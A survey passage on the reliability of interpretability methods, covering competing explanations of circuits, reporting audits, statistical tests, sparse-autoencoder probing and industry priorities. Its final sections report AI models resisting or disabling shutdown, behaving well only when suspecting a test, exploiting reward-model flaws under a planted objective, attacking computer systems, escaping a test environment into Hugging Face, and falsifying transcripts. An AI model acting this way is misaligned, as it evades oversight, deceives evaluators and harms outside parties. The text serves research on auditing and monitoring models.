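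Méloux and colleagues tried the two usual strategies. They first looked for circuits by running every possible part of the network alone, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they listed every reading of its neurons as logic gates that was consistent with the activations, and found 535.8 readings on average, or 45,543 in total. They then started from two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of neurons that matched each algorithm's variables with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent. Both algorithms passed, and together they could be placed in the network in 159 different ways.

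Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one valid placement, and none had exactly one interpretation of its circuits. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, presumably because the network had less spare capacity.

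These counts probably exaggerate how much the explanations disagree, because two circuits count as different even if one only adds a neuron that does no harm. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from some added noise, so each test is easy to pass. A language task with thousands of varied prompts would rule out far more explanations. The researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network, but its task, telling handwritten zeros from ones, is still simple. The most important result, that two different algorithms both achieved a perfect score in the same network, does not depend on the counts. It shows that a perfect score on this test is not enough to establish which algorithm a network uses.

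### Alignments flexible enough to fit anything

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a more general result about causal abstraction. DAS rotates a network's activations before swapping some of the coordinates. Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires a rotation, so Sutter and colleagues allow any reversible transformation of each layer. Their theorem has five assumptions:

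1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
3. At every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to match the algorithm's steps in order.
5. The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm that solves the task is a perfect abstraction of the network under interventions that take their values from real inputs. This is because the activations still identify the input exactly. A sufficiently complicated transformation can recover the input from them, compute whatever variable the algorithm needs, and after the swap produce an activation that leads to the required output. The transformation therefore carries out the algorithm itself, using the network for little more than a record of the input.

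The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that, ignoring rounding, the second holds almost surely for a transformer with random weights. But the theorem only establishes that a suitable transformation exists. The one in the proof overfits to an extreme degree and might be impossible to learn from a limited number of examples.

Experiments showed that training can often find such a transformation. Sutter and colleagues trained transformations on the IOI task for Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters and tested them on new sentences. Their algorithm had one variable, the order of the names. A flexible transformation reached nearly 100 per cent accuracy on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. For the largest model, it was this accurate at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. Rotations came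 close to a perfect score only once that model had finished training.

On the four-object task that Geiger and colleagues used to introduce DAS, rotations did worse in the third layer than in the earlier ones, as they had in the original work. This difference vanished with flexible transformations, so a conclusion about which layer holds a variable may depend on the kind of alignment the researcher permits. One wrong algorithm, which only stores the first object, stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of transformation. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their transformations were still not powerful enough for it.

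### Proposed remedies

Most researchers already restrict the alignment to rotations, and the theorem does not apply under that restriction. But the restriction assumes that networks store variables along straight directions, and there is good evidence that they do not always do so. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how much flexibility to allow, and compare the problem to the older dispute about probes that are powerful enough to memorise their labels. Researchers can use the controls from that dispute here too, by running the same search on a network with random weights and by reporting the simplest transformation that works instead of the best score. In the largest Pythia model, simpler transformations became sufficient as training progressed, so the amount of flexibility needed was informative even where the top score was not.

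Using several kinds of intervention can rule out explanations that a single kind of swap cannot. Removing components together revealed GPT-2's backups, and varying a signal gradually distinguished counterweights from units that switch on. Méloux and colleagues recommend that explanations meet more of the requirements of the original theory of causal abstraction, which include accounting for all the network's states and giving a causal reason for leaving out any component. This standard would have counted against many of their XOR circuits, which they tested with the rest of the network deleted. Applying it takes much more work, and even a larger set of tests cannot distinguish explanations whose predictions match on every test.

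Preferring the simplest explanation is of limited help. Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the circuit with the fewest parts did not single out one circuit, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. Training also doesn't necessarily produce simple mechanisms. The eight backup name movers are a real part of the IOI circuit, but a preference for simplicity would remove them first.

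The last option is to accept more than one explanation. Some explanations do not compete, because they describe the same process in more or less detail. For example, BERT's directions for word entailment also split into the identities of the two words. Both descriptions are correct, and the more detailed one explains the other. The XOR results are different, because Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations of the same behaviour at the same level of detail. For those cases, they suggest that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the network. Wu and colleagues defend DAS partly on these grounds. This standard works as long as the rival explanations make the same predictions wherever anyone intends to use them. If their predictions differ for an untested input or intervention, the next experiment should test that case, because until then a researcher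 can only guess which explanation to rely on.

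## Audits of published papers and proposed rules for reporting

When two different algorithms pass the same test on the same network, a researcher who reports only one has assumed something that rules out the other. Readers can judge the claim only if the paper states that assumption. Lin and Liu (2026) use an audit of published work to argue, in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, that papers in the field almost never state such assumptions.

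### Validation and identification

The idea of an identification assumption comes from causal inference, and economists use it routinely. Suppose people who took a training course earn more than people who did not. To conclude that the course raised their pay, an economist has to assume that, among people alike in age, schooling and other recorded respects, those who would have earned more anyway were no more likely to enrol. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the pay gap but does not test this assumption, so economists are expected to state and defend it.

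Lin and Liu apply the same distinction to neural networks. A validation score measures what changed when researchers intervened. Identification assumptions are the conditions under which that change supports the mechanism they claim. In the network that copies a number, for instance, patching the unused diagonal direction gets the same perfect score as patching the neuron that carries the number. A researcher who concludes from the score that a direction carries the number assumes that the patch did not activate an unused pathway.

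Other methods depend on assumptions of their own:

| Method | Usual score | Assumption the score does not test |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Change in the logit difference | The patch acts through pathways the network normally uses |
| Steering with SAE features | Change in behaviour | The dictionary contains the network's own basic features |
| Distributed alignment search | Interchange intervention accuracy | The search found a real variable and not an accidental pattern |
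| Probing with ablation | Drop in performance | The concept is stored in one place, and the ablation removes all of it |

The parallel with economics is imperfect because economists often cannot run the experiment they want, whereas interpretability researchers can overwrite an activation and see what happens. Interpretability researchers need few assumptions to say that changing a head changed the answer on the prompts they tried, but many more to say what the head does. The case for disclosure is therefore strongest for claims about a component's role.

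### What the audit found

Lin and Liu began with ten deliberately chosen papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. A single coder read them all. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five used a validation score as causal support without separating it from identification, and three did so partly. The other two, which separated validation from identification, were both critiques of existing methods, one of them by Makelov and colleagues.

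Two people then independently coded 30 papers, working only from each paper's title, abstract, method, venue and year. The table shows how often they agreed. Cohen's κ corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Krippendorff's α is a similar measure. Both are 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance.

| Question | Agreement | κ | α |
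|---|---|---|---|
| What kind of causal claim does the abstract make? | 80% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Does the paper disclose its assumptions? | 57% | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Does it test or stress them? | 77% | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Does a validation score stand in for them? | 77% | 0.43 | 0.40 |

On the last question, the coders would have agreed about 60 per cent of the time by chance, so 77 per cent agreement is weaker than it looks. Lin and Liu counted 19 of the 30 papers as using a score in place of assumptions when they resolved disagreements in the papers' favour, and 26 when they resolved them against the papers.

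Under the lenient count, all six papers on sparse autoencoders and all three on causal abstraction made the substitution, compared with two of seven on activation patching. Lin and Liu suggest that published warnings about misleading patches have made researchers who use patching more careful. That is plausible, but the groups are tiny, and a group that includes critiques will show fewer substitutions because critiques are about this distinction.

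Neither coder found a dedicated section on assumptions in any of the 30 papers, and Lin and Liu regard this result as robust. But an abstract does not show what sections a paper has, so the coders would probably have reported zero even if several papers had such a section. The result therefore adds almost nothing to the count from the first ten. The figure of 19 to 26 has a similar weakness, because a paper may state an assumption in its main text but not in its abstract.

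Further coding did not settle the matter. One of the two authors coded 20 of the abstracts and found substitution in 16. Another person recoded all 30, and their disclosure labels agreed with the lenient count barely more than expected by chance (κ = 0.08). Lin and Liu argue that disagreement about disclosure strengthens their case because it shows that papers do not state assumptions in a recognisable form. It could equally show that the coding rule is vague. High agreement that disclosure was missing would also have supported their case, so the level of agreement is a weak test of it.

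### Checking the audit against the papers

Several of the audit's descriptions are wrong. Lin and Liu write that Wang and colleagues patched 10 attention heads for the IOI task, but the circuit has 26. They recommend that the IOI paper state and test the assumption that its circuit covers every pathway, but Wang and colleagues had already defined completeness for this purpose, searched for sets of heads that violate it, and reported in their introduction that the circuit "fails to pass the most challenging tests". Lin and Liu still record the paper as having no test that could count against its claims. They also fault the IOI paper for not engaging with a concern that Makelov and colleagues raised a year later.

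Their account of Makelov and colleagues also gets the central experiment wrong. They say that activating a second direction, at right angles to the first, produced the same change in behaviour. In GPT-2, the effect of the misleading direction depended on combining its two parts. Patching only the part that later layers don't use removed none of the logit difference, and patching only the rest had much less effect than patching the whole direction.

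The audit also misdescribes *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) as ablating single neurons and assuming that neurons are the right unit of study. The paper swaps activations between inputs and ends by questioning whether neurons are the right unit. The audit makes a smaller mistake about *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), which found its features in a one-layer transformer rather than in GPT-2.

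Lin and Liu could have used the study by Huang and colleagues as a good example. It tested 300 explanations that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, sampled from those with a validation score of at least 0.8. The neurons fired on only 64 per cent of the phrases that their explanations covered, and the explanations covered only half of the phrases on which the neurons fired. Swapping the neurons' activations gave no evidence that they carry the concepts named. Huang and colleagues show how a score can miss such errors. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The score is based on five texts that strongly activate the neuron and five random ones. Random texts seldom contain "2001", so the false half of the explanation usually goes unnoticed.

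The distinction between validation and identification does not depend on the survey, so these mistakes do not undermine it. The mistakes do lower confidence in the codes that required judgement, since one person assigned those codes for the first ten papers. The audit is reasonable evidence that papers rarely include a dedicated section on assumptions, but weak evidence about how often they report a score instead.

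### Matching claims to evidence

Joshi and colleagues ran a larger audit that compares the wording of claims with the methods behind them. They placed both on Pearl's three levels (observation, intervention and counterfactuals) and computed

gap = max(0, level of the claim − level of the method)

A probe is an observational method, which is level 1. If a paper uses one to conclude that a model "encodes" grammatical number, the audit puts the claim at level 3 and records a gap of 2. Activation patching is level 2. If a paper uses it to claim to have found "the circuit" for a task, the gap is 1, because "the" can imply that no other circuit would work.

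Of 185 claims from 50 papers, 53.5 per cent had a gap, and 12.4 per cent had a gap of 2. The rate was almost the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space does not explain the gaps. The rate was highest in papers on circuit discovery, with an average of 64 per cent per paper, and lowest in applied work, with 35 per cent.

Language models did most of the classification. Claude Opus 4.5 produced the main labels with some human oversight, and seven models, including Opus, then repeated the task from a fixed prompt. Agreement among the models was α = 0.66 on the level of the method but 0.56 on the level of the claim, below the 0.6 that Joshi and colleagues had set as their threshold for substantial agreement. With the fixed prompt, Opus found gaps in 41.9 per cent of claims. Joshi and colleagues also recalculated their overall share of claims with gaps without the 12 gaps that rested only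 on conventional wording, such as a definite article, and got 47 per cent.

A gap does not mean that a finding is false. The coders ignored hedges such as "may encode", and researchers often use "encodes" to mean only that a probe can read the information. One paper in the sample described its result as the full reverse-engineering of an algorithm, and several groups have since replicated the result. Joshi and colleagues say they measured the risk that a reader takes a sentence to mean more than the evidence supports.

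They propose a one-page checklist on which researchers write down the quantity they measured, the level of their method and the level of their claim. If the claim is at a higher level than the method, researchers either strengthen the method or weaken the wording. They then list the alternatives they have not ruled out, the settings they varied and the limits of the result, for example "GPT-2 small, English subject-verb agreement".

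However, the checklist contradicts the audit's own coding rules. It gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an observational claim, while the audit coded "encodes" at the highest level. A researcher who used a probe and wrote "encodes" would pass the checklist but have the largest possible gap between claim and evidence in the audit. The checklist also treats interchange interventions as counterfactual evidence, while the audit classifies them as interventional. Researchers can hardly follow a rule about wording until its proponents agree on what the words mean. Until then, the most useful item on the checklist is naming the measured quantity, because it does not depend on how readers interpret the verb.

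### Hypothesis tests for circuits

Better wording tells readers what a researcher claims, but not how well the claim holds up. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three properties of an ideal circuit into statistical tests:

- **Equivalence.** On a random prompt, the circuit should be about as likely to outscore the full model as the reverse. It fails if the data show that its chance of doing better lies outside the range from 40 to 60 per cent.
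- **Independence.** Once researchers disable the circuit, the scores of what remains should reveal nothing about the full model's scores.
- **Minimality.** Every connection should matter. Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, remove one of its connections and record how much the score changes. Removing a real connection should have a larger effect than this at least 90 per cent of the time. They correct for the number of connections tested.

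They applied the tests to six circuits. Two belong to small transformers that researchers had compiled from programs, so the right answer was known.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled: reverse a sequence | pass | pass | pass |
| Compiled: proportion of "x" | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Program documentation | fail | fail | pass |
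| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

The compiled circuits show that a correct circuit can pass the tests. The induction and documentation circuits come from very small transformers, and the two GPT-2 circuits fail every test.

A pass means only that the test did not detect a departure from the ideal, and a test with too little data would detect none. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real departure. The equivalence test also counts how often the circuit outscores the model but ignores by how much. A circuit that always scored slightly below the model would fail, while one that scored far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest would pass. The table is therefore a poor guide to how far the GPT-2 circuits depart from the ideal.

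The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model's connections, so their faithfulness is not due to chance. But Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 per cent of the IOI circuit's connections, and about half of the greater-than circuit's, with little loss of faithfulness, so both circuits contain many connections they do not need.

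Shi and colleagues also found that, in the IOI and greater-than tasks, patching every connection in the model with activations from altered prompts did less damage than patching only the circuit's connections. The pattern disappeared when they used zeros instead of altered activations. A mixture of original and altered activations may disrupt the network more than a consistent set of altered ones. The researchers conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

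### Stating the task and the uncertainty

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a reporting procedure that covers circuits, probes and causal models alike. Researchers first state which questions about the network an explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure errors. The quality of an explanation *e* is then its expected error,

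*L*(*e*) = average over questions *q* of *D*(network's answer to *q*, answer that *e* gives)

where *D* measures how far apart two answers are. Interchange intervention accuracy fits this form, with swaps as the questions and the accuracy equal to 1 − *L*.

Researchers then report

1. the error that remains for the best explanation they found,
2. whether other explanations do equally well, in which case they report the whole set,
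3. how much the result varies with the data, random seeds and analysis choices,
4. how the result compares with a suitable null model, and
5. which kind of claim they are making and which alternatives remain open.

For the small XOR networks, the second item would require a paper to present both algorithms that scored 100 per cent, not only the one its researchers thought of first. Researchers could still choose questions that favour the explanation they prefer, but readers would be able to see that choice. Dropping a question also cannot reduce the number of explanations that answer all the remaining ones perfectly, and may increase it.

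The paper proposes that researchers follow these reporting rules as written, but the notation is optional. Most of the checks take little compute. A random rotation of the activations at one layer can serve as a null model without retraining, and researchers can estimate much of the sampling error from stored activations.

Asiaee works out the statistics of the third item in Certified Interventional Fidelity, a method for putting guaranteed margins of error on intervention scores. It applies to any score between 0 and 1, once the researcher has specified how to draw the inputs and interventions. With *n* tests fixed in advance, the true average lies within

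√(ln(2/δ) / 2*n*)

of the measured one, except with probability δ. For 1,000 tests and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.043. This guarantee fails if the researcher keeps checking the results and stops when they look good. The simplest remedy divides the 5 per cent risk of error among all the points at which someone might stop. That widens the margin after 1,000 tests to about 0.095.

A sharper version uses a series of imaginary bets. For each possible value *m* of the true average, a gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets that *m* is wrong. Each new score *Y* multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + λ(*Y* − *m*), where λ is a stake chosen before seeing *Y*. If *m* is correct, the bets are fair, and the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5 per cent. The method therefore rules out every *m* for which the money reaches 20 units. It rules out wrong values quickly when scores vary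 little, and in Asiaee's experiments it typically needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests.

Asiaee tested the method on five IOI circuits with 3 to 13 heads, scoring each by the share of the clean behaviour that patching restored. The average scores ranged from 0.959 to 0.972. After 2,000 prompts, the margin was about 0.070 with the simple method and 0.005 with the betting method, which certified that all five circuits recovered at least 95 per cent.

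The certificates are valid for all five circuits, even the three-head one, so they cannot be used to determine which heads belong in the explanation. Asiaee says that the method addresses estimation and not identification. The score also caps each result at 1, so a patch that overshoots the clean behaviour counts as a perfect recovery.

The certificate also applies only to the interventions the researcher specified. Asiaee kept the 256 most variable of 512 hidden neurons in a network that classifies handwritten digits, then tested the reduced network with swaps. When each retained neuron had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped, the reduced network agreed with the original 99 per cent of the time. At 50 per cent, agreement fell to 69 per cent. A paper that reported only the first figure, without the swap rate, would leave readers far too confident.

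Shared benchmarks remove some of this freedom by testing every method on the same tasks with the same metrics. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Aaron Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, has one track for finding circuits and another for locating the variables of a causal model. In the circuit track, the best methods either approximated patching to estimate each component's effect or learned which connections to keep. DAS did best at locating variables, while features from sparse autoencoders did no better than neurons. Such results help a researcher choose a method, but a high rank is still a validation score, and the explanation a method produces for a new network needs its own evidence.

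### Adoption and objections

Lin and Liu want conferences such as NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML to add disclosure to their submission checklists. Authors would state in the abstract whether their paper makes a causal claim and, if so, name its identification strategy. In the main text, they would number their assumptions, explain what would test or count against each one, and discuss how the conclusions would change if that assumption failed.

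Researchers can adopt a new score more easily than a disclosure rule. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024), the other critique among Lin and Liu's first ten papers, asks two things of an intervention meant to change one property in a network's activations. Completeness measures how fully it changes that property, and selectivity how well it leaves others alone. The two combine into

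reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

An intervention that does nothing is perfectly selective but has low completeness, so this formula penalises it heavily. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) uses the same three scores to compare a new method with three older ones. The scores improve measurement, but the later paper measures selectivity with another probe. A score designed to expose an unstated assumption therefore depends on a new assumption, that this probe reads the activations correctly.

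The most serious objection to disclosure rules is that authors could paste in a standard list of assumptions, and reviewers could check that the list exists without asking whether the assumptions are true. Lin and Liu acknowledge this risk and propose that reviewers look for assumptions that a result could contradict. But their own coders, using a written rubric, agreed only 57 per cent of the time on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, and busy reviewers are unlikely to do better. A rule that requires a specific experiment, such as the same analysis on a randomised network, is easier to enforce because reviewers can see whether the paper includes it.

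Others may think it is too early for formal rules because researchers still disagree about what a feature is. Lin and Liu reply that they do not impose any particular theory of causation and only ask researchers to state what their interventions already assume. This is a good answer for a paper that claims to have found a mechanism, but it is less convincing for early work, where researchers may learn which assumptions matter only after an experiment has gone wrong. For example, no one could have listed the absence of the dormant pathway as an assumption before Makelov and colleagues discovered it.

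A third objection is that some interpretability research is engineering and should be judged by whether it works. Lin and Liu exempt papers that avoid causal language. Joshi and colleagues answer that success on a test task is informative only if it carries over to the real task, and they cite probes built on sparse autoencoders that failed when the data changed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that a usefulness benchmark can also produce false discoveries if it has no null model. Both replies are sound, but neither requires an engineer to identify the true mechanism. An engineer can support a claim that a tool is useful by testing it on new data and against a simple baseline.

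The exemption for exploratory work in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is sensible, because a researcher without a hypothesis cannot yet choose the right null model. But a researcher could avoid the extra experiments by calling a study exploratory and still describe its result as "the circuit" for a task. The exemption works only if researchers also present their conclusions as exploratory, and if anyone who later relies on the result as a mechanism runs the tests that the first paper was allowed to skip.

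## Evidence from use: what AI companies ask of interpretability

An AI company that wants to stop a model from misbehaving can judge an interpretability method by whether it helps with that. This is a third standard, alongside exploration and strict causal testing. Researchers apply a finding to a practical task with a checkable outcome and compare the result with those of simpler methods. The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved towards this standard since 2025. Disappointing results with sparse autoencoders were a major reason for DeepMind's change.

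### The 2025 results on sparse autoencoders

Researchers had mostly judged SAEs by how accurately they rebuild a network's activations from a few active latents, without knowing how much error was acceptable. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) instead tested them on training probes, a task with a clear outcome. The study used 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page, and worked mainly with Gemma-2-9B. An ordinary probe reads the activations directly, while the study's SAE probes read only the latents that differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128. If latents stand for meaningful concepts, an SAE probe should make fewer errors than an ordinary probe when training examples are scarce, imbalanced or mislabelled, or when the test prompts differ from the training prompts.

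Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a practitioner who uses separate validation data to choose a method for each task, so that SAEs would not get credit for lucky test scores. They compared the practitioner's scores with five ordinary methods available and with SAE probes added. When data were plentiful and balanced, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. When data were scarce or imbalanced, adding SAE probes did not meaningfully improve the score. Validation data are a poor guide when labels are wrong or prompts change, so in those cases the researchers compared an SAE probe directly with a standard linear probe. The SAE probe had no advantage with wrong labels and often did worse on changed prompts.

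One apparent success depended on a weak baseline. SAE probes beat the baseline on 2.2 per cent of tasks when they read only the last token of a prompt, and on 19.6 per cent when they could use each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. The figure fell to 8.7 per cent when the baseline included an ordinary probe that could also draw on the whole prompt. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that, although "we really wanted SAEs to win", promising results kept disappearing once the team looked hard for a strong baseline.

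At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues ran a parallel study in 2025 on a single safety task, detecting harmful intent in prompts to a Gemma chat model. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others, drawn from different datasets and using different jailbreaks. Some harmless prompts quoted a dangerous request but only asked for something like a word count. The team measured performance by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

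The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on the new prompts. No single latent could fit even the training data. A probe with about 20 latents did well on familiar data but clearly worse on the new prompts, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. They also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. Compared with probes trained on the original activations, these scored 0.002 lower on familiar data and 0.048 lower on the new prompts. The reconstruction had evidently lost information that mattered most in unfamiliar conditions.

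SAEs did help the team find faults in its data. In an early version, a latent that responded to question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts, because only the harmless set contained questions. Correcting this presumably helped the ordinary probe too. Kantamneni and colleagues also used SAEs to find similar faults, but could find them with ordinary probes as well.

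Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both studies, so the two are not fully independent. Probing is also only one possible use of an SAE. Smith and colleagues think no single negative result should count for much. They were more troubled that the field had invested so heavily in SAEs and found so few clear successes, and they gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

### Google DeepMind's pragmatic approach

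In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., December 2025), the DeepMind team announced that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. It now works on problems it considers important for making artificial general intelligence safe. Progress towards full explanations had disappointed the team. SAEs leave an error that shows no sign of going away, self-repair makes ablations hard to interpret, and most existing methods struggle with large models that act as agents and reason at length. Meanwhile, newer models had begun to show behaviour worth studying directly, such as noticing that they are being tested.

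Each project in the new scheme has a distant goal, which the team calls a North Star, and a proxy task that researchers can do on today's models. If the goal is to detect hidden aims in future systems, the proxy task might be to extract an aim someone planted in a current model. A task qualifies only if success would convince the researchers that they were closer to the goal. The team thinks that, by this test, it learned little from months of making SAE reconstructions more accurate.

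Exploration remains part of the scheme, in short sprints like those Nanda recommends to newcomers. Researchers choose a setting where they are likely to find something interesting, and end the sprint by looking for a task that can test their idea. If they can't find one, they move on. In one project, researchers compared a model trained to reason step by step with the base model it came from. The models' predictions differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those that begin with "Wait" and reconsider an earlier step. The researchers guessed that the base model could already backtrack but did not do so at the right times. They then generated text with the base model, using the reasoning model to determine when to backtrack, and this hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

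Nanda and colleagues ask that the final check not rely only on interpretability's own concepts. Suppose a latent has a causal effect and its top examples suggest that it represents awareness of being tested. They consider this weaker evidence than finding that a vector built from test-related prompts makes a model more likely to commit blackmail in a test scenario. A proxy task can also be a single prediction about an intervention. For instance, if one direction in the activations controls refusal, removing it should make a model comply with harmful requests. This check is itself a causal test, but it requires a much less detailed hypothesis than causal scrubbing, because the researcher need not specify the rest of the computation.

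The team also recommends trying the simplest methods first, including ones that do not look inside the model. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. From its written reasoning, the researchers guessed that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied, so they did not investigate further. This explanation does not cover every model, because the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally still resisted shutdown under the same instruction.

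A proxy task can also stop measuring progress towards the goal. Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now", which could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a mostly favourable review, regards this as the main risk of the approach. To address it, Nanda's team keeps looking for ways in which the task and the goal could diverge, but this depends on researchers thinking of the right ones.

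### Test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The DeepMind team's leading example is Anthropic's pre-release investigation of Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that the model never misbehaved in 100 scenarios designed to elicit misconduct, but in more than 80 of them it wrote that it suspected a test. Its good behaviour might therefore not carry over to real use.

Anthropic's researchers looked for directions in the activations that might carry this suspicion. Some came from a single pair of prompts:

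*v* = activation on "The following is a fictional scenario" − activation on "The following is a real scenario"

They then steered the model away from such a direction by subtracting a multiple of *v* from its activations. The model voiced suspicion less often, and with some directions its rate of misconduct rose to 8 or 9 per cent, though in most settings the rate was between 0 and 5 per cent. Steering along random directions changed neither the suspicion nor the misconduct, so a general disturbance of the network does not explain the result. According to Nanda and colleagues, directions from SAEs did no better than this simple subtraction.

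The random control does not rule out other explanations. Nanda and colleagues point out that *v* might contain concepts related to misconduct, in which case steering would cause the bad behaviour rather than reveal it. They doubt this happened, but they also report that many vectors stopped the model from voicing any suspicion without making it commit blackmail. If suspicion alone had been holding the model back, all of these vectors should have led to blackmail. The model may still have recognised the test without mentioning it, or the successful vectors may have done more than remove suspicion. The lower rates are also weak evidence on their own. A model that misbehaves 3 per cent of the time would show no misconduct in 100 independent scenarios about one time in twenty.

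The two companies describe the model's motives differently. Nanda and colleagues write that it deliberately chose the most ethical action in order to pass the test. Henry reports that Anthropic thinks recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles, and that even the steered model did no worse than its predecessor, at about 11 per cent. The measured rates do not favour either account, but they support the conclusion an auditor most needed, that the original score of zero was not a safe guide to the model's behaviour elsewhere.

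### Auditing games

Nobody knows the right answer in a real investigation, so in an auditing game one group plants a known objective in a model and another group searches for it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published such a game in 2025. They trained a model on invented documents about supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws, and it went on to exploit others described only in the documents. Its hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models, even by exploiting their flaws.

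Four teams investigated the model without knowing how Marks and colleagues had trained it. Three found the objective, using techniques that included SAEs, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and analysis of the training data. The fourth team failed, but it had neither the weights nor the training data, so its failure does not show which of them mattered. The training data made the task easier because, as Nanda and colleagues note, a small fraction of it consisted of obviously suspicious documents, and some solutions amounted to an elaborate search of the text. They admire the study but doubt that such solutions would work on a model whose objective nobody had planted.

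*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces a method that trains one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description. The method was tested on an automated benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, one trained to pursue aims its developers would not want. Agents given the descriptions did better than the baselines and could succeed without access to the model's training data. Anthropic also used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output did not mention this.

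The training rewards accurate reconstruction, not true descriptions, so a description could help rebuild an activation and still contain false statements. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, an essay against the DeepMind approach, objects that the describing model can invent thoughts and that nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a given description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings on Opus 4.6 with independent methods, such as other interpretability techniques. This is a good way to use the tool, because even descriptions that are sometimes wrong can save investigators time if they test them afterward. Relying on the descriptions alone to flag problems would be riskier.

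### Anthropic's change of priorities

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar shift. The team had aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how those parts interact. Its attribution graphs belong to that programme. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that over the past year the team has turned to work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team still does basic research on how models think and generalise, now at several levels of abstraction.

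Part of the reason is that reading what a model writes, the easiest way to monitor it, may become less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's. A monitor that reads activations might catch what the text omits. Sina's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026) reports that Anthropic does not yet consider such monitors reliable enough to be the main defence, but finds them useful for catching problems that other monitors miss.

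The other reason is a growing need to explain incidents. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions that their developers had forbidden. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted and which parts of its situation led to the decision. Lindsey says his team has put a lot of work into these investigations and into explaining the results to the public. These questions are narrower than asking how a whole network works, and a partial answer may be enough to fix the cause.

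In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI that were working on a cybersecurity benchmark broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluator METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Henry writes that they worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts, and that METR found small falsifications by the agents in roughly 7 per cent of those it evaluated. Neither METR's report nor OpenAI's mentions interpretability. The main model was no longer available to query, so nobody could study its activations. OpenAI said that its existing monitor of written reasoning would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach, but it had not been running. That simple tool could have been enough in this case, but the falsified transcripts are a reason to want evidence that does not depend on what a model writes.

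### The case for complete explanations

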